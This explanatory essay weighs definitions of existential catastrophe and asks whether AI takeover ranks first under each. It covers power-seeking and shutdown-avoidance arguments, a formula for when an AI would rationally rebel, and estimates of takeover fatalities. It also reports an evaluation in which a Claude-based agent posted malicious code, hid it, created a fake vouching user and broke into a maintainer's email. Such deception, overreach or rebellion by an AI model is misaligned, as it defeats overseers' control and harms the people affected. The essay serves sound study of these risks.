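# Whether AI Takeover Ranks First Under Every Definition of Existential Catastrophe

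## The definitions, and how AI came to be ranked first

An existential risk is, roughly, the chance of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. When philosophers and forecasters compare hazards such as nuclear war, climate change, asteroids, pandemics and artificial intelligence, they usually rank AI first and engineered pandemics second. An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that somebody deliberately modified or designed. These rankings depend on estimates of probability and on how existential catastrophe is defined, and not everyone uses the same definition.

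Suppose a company builds AI systems to run research and logistics, and the systems take control of the world's armies, power grids, factories and governments against their builders' intentions. Nobody dies, and people may live comfortably, but neither they nor their descendants can ever again change a law, replace the systems or have any say in where civilisation goes. The systems spend the resources of Earth, and later of other planets, on something of no value to anyone. This is not an existential catastrophe if the term requires the death of all humans, or a number of deaths above some threshold, but for a person who cares about what humanity could have become, it is about as bad as extinction.

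Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the powerlessness of surviving humans as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. They point out that powerless humans could still be numerous and prosperous. They also argue that evidence for one endpoint is not evidence for another. For example, a process that wrecked institutions everywhere would need some further mechanism to kill the scattered survivors.

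An AI takeover happens when AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, like the eight billion in the example. It can also happen without any seizure of power, if institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody can take them back. Succession means that AI replaces humans as the beings who run civilisation. Lock-in means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. If a person or group brings this about using AI that obeys them, it is human-led lock-in, not an AI takeover.

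How likely an event is, how much it would destroy, and whether it meets a definition of existential catastrophe are separate questions. A pandemic that killed four billion people might be more likely than the bloodless takeover above, and would be far worse for those who lived through it, but it would not meet the best-known definition if the survivors rebuilt.

### Whose future is at stake

That definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and severely limit what it could achieve. Bostrom deliberately left out anything humanity could recover from. He classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, separately as "endurable" risks, however horrible.

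In 2013 Bostrom reworded his definition to cover risks that threaten either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of most of its potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" matters because everything dies out eventually, and "desirable" makes it explicit that the potential is for something good. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay that compares these wordings, adds that such a catastrophe could be slow or go unnoticed.

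Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord in terms of "humanity". The difference can seem large for AI, because a machine that wiped out every human would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Ord narrows the difference by extending "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. He starts from humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral argument. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the two definitions "essentially equivalent", and for most purposes they are. They could differ on a machine that is extremely intelligent but indifferent to moral reasons. Such a machine fits Bostrom's phrase but not Ord's extended "humanity", although Bostrom's later insistence on "desirable" development has much the same effect as Ord's restriction to moral agents.

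*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) illustrates the trouble this causes with a story. Somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies improve themselves until they far surpass humans. They destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, at least by the standards of people who measure progress by technology and expansion, fulfilled its potential. Taken literally, the 2002 definition therefore does not count this as an existential catastrophe, even though Bostrom plainly counts such events as one.

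Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction. The narrower definition has a problem of good extinction: if humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, *Homo sapiens* will be extinct, but nothing will have gone wrong. Torres tentatively suggests a definition that protects the present population and whatever future populations "we care about". This handles both cases, but people can still disagree about which future populations to care about.

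Scholars have not settled on a single definition. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) could find only one author whose definition covered extinction alone, but they also cite others, including Torres, who say this narrow usage is the most common. Both observations may be right, since academic definitions tend to be broad, while Convergence Analysis criticizes writers who say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction.

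Some scholars also include the collapse of global civilisation, meaning the loss of advanced civilisation. Strict versions of this definition count a collapse only if civilisation never recovers. A mass-death definition sets a minimum death toll, such as a tenth of humanity within five years, regardless of what happens to the survivors.

### Greaves's menu and the threshold α

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts definitions of existential catastrophe by what an event must destroy to count as one: humanity itself, the value its future would actually have had, the expected value of that future, or humanity's potential.

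She considers extinction a useful concept but too narrow a definition, even after she widens it to the premature end of all Earth-originating intelligent and sentient life, under which suitable AI successors could carry humanity on. The definition leaves out a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. It can also misdate the catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime whose surveillance makes revolt impossible and which lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime did most of the damage millennia earlier.

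Greaves's next option is to define an existential catastrophe by the value an event actually removes. This is simple, but we can't tell whether an event qualifies until we know how the rest of history goes. If humans overthrew their AI rulers after three centuries and went on to flourish, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. Trivial acts can also qualify, because helping a stranger across a road might, through an unlikely chain of accidents, lead to a dictatorship a century later.

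Expected value avoids the wait. It is the average value of all the ways the future might go, each weighted by its probability, and it can fall on the day of the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this definition: an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves makes "large fraction" precise with a threshold, α:

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

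Here V is the value of the future, C is the event being assessed, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value that C removes, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would remove. C is an existential catastrophe if the first is more than α times the second. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% "would also be reasonable".

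Whether α is 90% or 50% matters a good deal for AI. If extinction is worth 0 and humanity's present prospects are worth 100, an event must leave less than 10 to count as an existential catastrophe with α at 90%, and less than 50 with α at 50%. A takeover by AI systems that go on to build a future worth 30 therefore counts with α at 50% but not at 90%. The takeover at the start of this section leaves nothing of value, so it counts at both. It would still count if there were a 1% chance that humans would one day regain control and their old prospects, because that would raise the remainder only to about 1.

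It is hard for a pandemic to count as an existential catastrophe on the same scale. If a pandemic leaves a one-in-five chance that civilisation never recovers, and we assume that recovery restores everything and failure to recover is worth nothing, the remainder is 80. To count, it would have to make permanent ruin more than 50% likely under the 50% threshold, and more than 90% likely under the other.

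Greaves adds two refinements in her preferred version. "Given C" means what C would bring about rather than what news of C would be evidence for, and the loss must be permanent. If the loss could be temporary, a sadist who created and tortured an astronomical number of people within one century and then died would have caused an existential catastrophe, even if life afterwards returned to normal.

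The last definition, and the one most of the literature uses, is based on humanity's potential. Greaves asks what potential could mean. If it means the best future still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has destroyed almost none of it, because the best future remains possible. If it means how well things would go provided humanity always acted for the best, we would have to assume that the failures people worry about won't happen. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value. Ord leaves his threshold vague, but writes that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and "very little remains", which sounds closer to a loss of 90% than 50%.

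All the broader definitions need a view about what is worth having. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value and takes for granted utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics. It assumes that value adds up across lives, that technology should transform the species, and that the far future matters enormously. They argue that most people do not hold these views. Greaves concedes part of this. Her benchmark assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she notes that some theories of population ethics do not clearly support the assumption. Definitions limited to extinction or mass death avoid this dispute because applying them only requires counting survivors, but they exclude a permanent takeover that kills no one.

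### From fourth place to first

In 2002 Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways in which intelligent life might go extinct. He listed them in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion more than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third. A genetically engineered biological agent was fifth.

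His example of the fourth was a machine that receives a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. The example doesn't quite fit in a list of ways Earth-originating intelligent life could end, because it belongs there only if the calculator is not itself intelligent life.

By 2020 the order was different. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that Ord considered unaligned AI the single greatest risk to humanity's future. "Unaligned" means, roughly, that a system's goals are not the ones people wanted it to have. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total from all sources was one in six. In a critical essay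 on the book, Fodor (2020) attributes roughly ten of those approximately seventeen percentage points to AI and another three to engineered pandemics.

Both leading figures are for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not extinction alone. This makes AI's rise since 2002 harder to interpret, because Bostrom's ranking covered only extinction. He put futures in which intelligent life survives but goes permanently wrong into other categories. Some of AI's gain may come from Ord's broader definition and some from a changed view of the technology, but the two lists alone are not enough to separate these effects.

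AI's lead is also less secure than it looks, because Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high, the risk is 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics. If the pandemic figure is also three times too low, pandemics rank above AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) finds even that margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, however, disputes that Ord gives enough support for his pandemic estimate, and if it is right, AI's lead over pandemics grows.

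Ord's 1 in 10 may also cover more than AI systems seizing control. He concentrates on that scenario, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future that AI controls, and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes it as unclear whether the figure covers all three or only the first. If it includes obedient AI in the hands of a would-be dictator, then part of the risk that ranks AI first is human-led lock-in, and the figure for AI takeover itself is lower than 1 in 10.

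### What "p(doom)" refers to

Public discussion now mostly gives probabilities without the definitions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, took the post as a sign that "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", had suddenly become mainstream.

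Writers define p(doom) differently. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and explains that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It then lists estimates as if they were comparable: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose figure is for a "catastrophic outcome". Hinton calls all such numbers gut feeling. His estimate looks close to Musk's, but the two may disagree sharply if one means extinction and the other means loss of control.

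The mathematician Timothy Gowers is more careful, and says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that "x-risk" will mean only extinction by AI. He estimates that cutting the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the people now alive. Someone using Ord's definition could accept the same probability but put the loss far higher, because it would include the future.

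Time horizons slip as well. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which is less than half as long.

Hubinger's and Ord's figures are both about one in ten, but Ord's covers any destruction of humanity's potential over a century, while Hubinger's covers only the death of every human within ten years. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and thinks AI might also take over but leave people alive should put the risk to humanity's potential even higher, unless the AI systems that replaced humanity would often build something valuable.

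### Five outcomes compared

The table below applies the definitions to five outcomes, each assumed to be final and known. On that assumption, Greaves's test of value actually lost gives the same answers as the potential-based column, so the table omits it. "All humans dead" means that no successors of any value remain. Worthless AI rule is the bloodless takeover described earlier, in which machines keep industry and technology running. The flourishing AI realises most of the good that was open to humanity, and the dictatorship keeps most people in misery without killing them in large numbers. The collapse column uses the strict version, in which civilisation never recovers.

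| Outcome | Extinction-only | Mass-death (10% in five years) | Collapse-based (strict) | Potential-based | Expected-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans dead | Counts | Counts, if the deaths come fast enough | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Humans powerless under worthless AI rule | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Flourishing AI in place of humans | Counts if only *Homo sapiens* matters; not if successors do | Counts only if humans die en masse | Does not count | Does not count for Bostrom; nor for Ord, if the AIs are moral agents | Does not count, if the loss stays below α |
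| Permanent human dictatorship | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Counts, if the loss exceeds α |
| Pandemic kills half of humanity, then recovery | Does not count | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count, unless permanent ruin was very likely when it struck |

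## The case that AI comes first under any definition

Many of the researchers who worry most about AI think the choice of definition hardly affects the ranking. After resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X, "No other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios. He did not specify a definition of existential catastrophe. His claim holds under every definition only if AI is more likely than any other hazard to cause each of human extinction, mass death, permanent collapse, and the loss of humanity's potential.

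The simplest argument for ranking AI first under every definition is that it would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), believe it would. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They expect an AI smarter than humans to consume the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal, killing humanity in the process. They don't mean the book's title as a complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, almost every AI takeover ends in extinction, so the probability of an AI catastrophe is nearly the same under most of the definitions.

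People who expect some takeovers to leave survivors can still put AI first, and they have three main arguments for doing so.

### Any weapon that humans could use

1. An AI able to take power from all of humanity could use any means of destruction that humans have or could build.
2. Those means include engineered pathogens.
3. So if a pathogen could cause enough deaths to meet a definition, the AI could cause them too, and if a pathogen could not, the AI could try something else.
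4. Therefore AI is at least as great a risk as engineered pandemics under any definition based on deaths.

*The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists some other means. An AI with internet access could break into computers everywhere, trick people into acting for it through fake messages and payments, and take control of autonomous or even nuclear weapons.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. An army could commit any burglary that a burglar could, but burglars still commit more burglaries. Similarly, a terrorist group or a careless laboratory could start an engineered pandemic without any AI takeover, and an AI able to release a pathogen might have no reason to. The argument shows that the worst an AI could do is at least as bad as the worst a pathogen could do, but a ranking by probability also depends on what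 the AI would do.

Some people would add the cases in which humans use AI to design a pathogen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes these among the paths to "doom". But they are not AI takeovers, and anyone who counts them towards AI's total has to decide whether to subtract them from the total for pandemics.

### Survivors and recovery

1. A pathogen cannot plan. It may mutate, but it cannot notice that an island is still uninfected and find a way there.
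2. An AI could look for survivors, change its methods when one failed, and stop people from rebuilding.
3. Killing the last survivors and preventing recovery are among the hardest steps on the way to extinction or permanent collapse.
4. So a disaster of a given size is more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse if an AI is behind it.

The third premise has good support. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into stages. The harm has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then survival or recovery has to fail. A disease that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would still leave eight million scattered survivors. In a pandemic, no one is trying to prevent containment, survival or recovery unless attackers continue their efforts after the disease spreads. A hostile AI could work to bring about every stage at once.

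But this only helps if the AI still has a reason to continue once it has won. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions one possible reason, which is that an AI might wipe out or enslave humans so that they could never threaten its power. Enslaving people would be enough to remove the threat, and disarming and watching them might be too, so this motive alone doesn't imply extinction. The mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares describe doesn't require this motive, since people would die because the AI had used up what they need to survive.

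The argument is also weaker for collapse than it first appears. Under the strict collapse-based definition, a takeover in which machines keep an advanced economy running is not an existential catastrophe unless "civilisation" means human civilisation.

### Permanent by nature

1. A takeover gives AI systems effectively all power, including the power to stop humans from taking it back.
2. AI systems do not grow old, and they can make copies of themselves, so their rule need not weaken as human regimes do.
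3. So a takeover is very likely to be permanent.
4. AI systems that seized power against their developers' intentions would probably use it for things of little value.
5. So a takeover permanently removes most of the good future open to humanity, even if nobody dies.

This argument applies to the potential-based and expected-value definitions. Tarsney gives another reason to expect an AI takeover to be permanent. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Humans could not count on such an AI to reform itself after taking over.

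Nor does permanence have to be certain. Suppose again that humanity's present prospects are worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Let *v* be the value of a future that AI runs, and *p* the probability that humans regain control and all their old prospects. A takeover then leaves an expected value of

100*p* + *v*(1 − *p*).

If the AI's future is worthless, the takeover counts under Greaves's 50% threshold as long as *p* is below 50%, and under the 90% threshold as long as *p* is below 10%. If the AI's future is worth 30, the takeover meets the 50% threshold only if *p* is below about 29%, and it doesn't meet the 90% threshold for any value of *p*.

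The fourth premise is therefore more vulnerable than the third. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) lists several grounds on which philosophers might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. The world may be no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed, our descendants might suffer, or our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The first two grounds apply just as much to extinction by disease, so they give no reason to lower AI's rank relative to pandemics. The third does give a reason, because a pandemic leaves no replacements. Someone who accepts it can agree that a takeover would be permanent and still deny that it would be an existential catastrophe.

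### Extinction and takeover in the 2026 warnings

All three arguments begin with an AI that has taken over or could do so. For any definition, the risk from takeover is a product:

P(takeover) × P(the event counts, given a takeover).

The arguments above mostly concern the second factor. For the first, people often rely on researchers' judgement, but researchers do not all estimate the same thing.

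Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon improve itself, but did not explain how it would wipe humans out. Extinction also counts under the broader definitions, unless the deaths come too slowly for a mass-death definition or the AI leaves valuable successors, so with those exceptions his figure is a minimum for AI under them too. That minimum is already above Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It does not settle whether AI ranks first under a mass-death definition, because many pandemics that would never cause extinction would also count.

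Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. In an interview a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

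He was less definite about deaths. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon after if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". He made a similar distinction in his September statement. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without better alignment, and added that "most people could die" if that happened.

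*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) opens with a starker line from the lectures, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This is a claim about mass death, and it is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the most likely single cause can still have a probability well below one half. The claim in Wells's subtitle, that AI will probably kill "most of us", is stronger than the remarks he quotes.

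Christiano and Hubinger may therefore disagree less than it appears from their numbers. If a takeover has a 50% chance and one takeover in five kills everyone, the chance of extinction is 10%.

### Would AI seek power at all?

The main theoretical reason to expect a takeover is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that controlling the whole world is useful for "just about any aim one might have". Thorstad disputes that this gives AI systems a strong enough motive to take over. If he is right, P(takeover) falls, and the risk from takeover falls in the same proportion under every definition. If Ord's figure for AI covers only takeover, a fall of more than two thirds would put it below his figure for engineered pandemics.

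Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world, and only partly because they expect to fail. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

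The argument requires a system that cares so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it would accept human disempowerment to get what it wants. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not severely enough to support the argument. Thorstad finds the known examples of misalignment much too mild as well. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He thinks language models understand instructions far better than such simple systems do. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

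This last piece of evidence is weak, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict how it acts in the middle of a task. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example that Christiano used in Toronto, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a false user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. So a capable language model does sometimes override people to finish a task, but that is far less than seeking permanent control of humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), published before Christiano's lectures, concludes that the empirical case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantially more evidence, and one such incident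 is not enough.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Suppose one choice leaves open every possibility that another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and perhaps more. Then the first choice is optimal under at least as many shuffles of the rewards as the second. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most shuffles the agent does better to avoid it. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent with eight states shuts itself down because it gives shutdown the highest value, 3, but a random shuffle would put the 3 on shutdown only one time in eight.

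He has three objections:

- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.
- Engineers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.
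- Training does not shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her, and the fact that a shuffle could reverse his values does not make it likely that he would have ended up a robber.

Turner has since moved somewhat in this direction. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that convergence depends on how an AI chooses its actions and does not follow from the nature of plans alone. He does not claim that advanced AI would be safe.

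Tarsney defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence, partly in reply to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that it is not always clear which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees this. An agent that wants only to reach one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. We cannot predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

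Near-absolute power is different because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can get what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney concludes that most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where no one can hope for anything like total control.

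*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a different argument, responding to a related critique by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. It treats the human ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent whatever its goal, so it does not need to count goals or shuffle rewards. But this establishes only the direction of the incentive, and Thorstad's complaint is largely about its strength.

The best reply on strength comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose formulation of the power-seeking argument Thorstad takes as his target. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work, and sets out what would make rebellion rational for an AI. A simplified version of his framework is that the AI rebels if

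*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is how much the AI values the power it would gain, *I* is its aversion to the means of gaining it, *F* is its aversion to a failed attempt, and *S* is how satisfied it would be without rebelling. Take an AI for which *A* is 12, *I* is 5, *F* is 40 and *S* is 10. With a 50% chance of success, rebellion is worth −16.5, so the AI stays obedient. Now suppose it is powerful enough to take over easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success rises to 99%, and it can pick a method it has no objection to, so *I* falls to zero. Rebellion is now worth about 11.5, so the AI rebels, although it values world control only slightly more than its present situation. Carlsmith argues that only a very weak form of instrumental convergence is necessary in these conditions.

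This answers Thorstad's bank robber example only if the robber's scruples are about methods, such as threatening the cashier, and not about the result. An AI that dislikes human disempowerment itself will dislike it however it comes about, and if that brings *A* down to 9, no chance of success is high enough. So the disagreement comes down to whether training reliably produces AI systems that care enough about the result.

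Carlsmith calls the part of the argument about the AI's incentives "much less clear," even for superintelligent systems. He finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence could take over alone if capabilities rise very fast, because other powerful AI systems would already exist and could help restrain it. Those systems might also join it or rebel separately. He therefore expects that at some point humans will keep their power only if they restrict what AI systems can do, or if the systems choose not to take it.

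## If only extinction counts: would a takeover kill everyone?

Some people prefer an extinction-only definition because it is easy to check. We only need to know whether anyone is alive, not how good the future could have been. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, chose to estimate the chance of extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, because both were precise enough to compare with other events.

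The drawback is that an extinction-only definition excludes any takeover that spares even a small population. If AI systems seized the world, killed 99% of humanity and kept the other eighty million people on reserves forever, that would not count as an existential catastrophe. AI's rank therefore depends heavily on how often a successful takeover would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly always would, while others who worry about takeover think it usually would not.

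### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover has about a 25% chance of killing every human and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. People now cite the estimate against Yudkowsky and Soares, but he originally wrote it to explain why he thought the danger of extinction was much higher than somebody else did.

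He starts with an AI that has effectively all power and no reason at all to keep people alive. He thinks it would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. Its factories and power plants would multiply until they boiled the oceans or stripped the biosphere for energy and materials. Soares argues the same in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which covers only an AI that is truly indifferent to humans.

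But sparing people would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt expects this to take less than a month, and thinks it would very likely take less than a year. The AI would permanently lose some resources during the delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what it could eventually use. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading) might take only a trillionth.

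So a very weak motive could be enough, and Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have one. It might care slightly about humans as a result of its training, or it might expect to gain by sparing us. For instance, it could one day meet aliens who care what happened to us and would reward it for keeping us alive. It could also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a distant civilisation might devote some of its resources to the AI's goals if it predicted that the AI would spare humans in return.

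He then puts the chance that a weak motive would not be enough at about 20%. The AI might be so impatient that it would not accept even a month's delay, although an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. Several AI systems might be racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals. Or the AI might never get round to protecting people, as people and organisations rarely get round to easy tasks that are very low on their list.

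Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He raises this slightly because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

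An AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many more. Or an AI might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it could pick up strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

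| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If we treat them as independent, the total is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, and he is not predicting that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

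Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He put the chance that the AI itself cares enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on us at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to do so at about 75%, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If these were independent, at least one would hold 84% of the time, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, an AI would be less likely to care about rescuing us, and others would be less likely to offer it anything to do so. The combined figure should therefore be lower. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion leads to something like extinction to about 25%. With the other rows of the table unchanged, this would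 make the total about 32%.

### Would it care in the right way?

The fact that AIs could spare humans using few resources is only weak evidence that they would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines machines that enclose the Sun to collect its energy. If they left a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, they would lose less than a billionth of that energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. Humans could not expect to earn the sunlight through work either, just as feeding horses was not always profitable once cars arrived. The machines could probably use the sunlight to produce something worth more to them than anything humans would make with it.

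Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a superintelligent AI would leave us alone just because the solar system is large. Greenblatt doesn't think this, and his kind of trade doesn't depend on humans having anything to sell. Yudkowsky also accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky and Greenblatt disagree about how likely the AI is to want people alive.

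In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI systems won't pick up a little concern for everything they read about, because such concern looks like a human quirk that may come from peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if an AI did acquire a small preference for "free people getting what they want", they argue, its other preferences would distort it. They note that people who want to preserve nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too.

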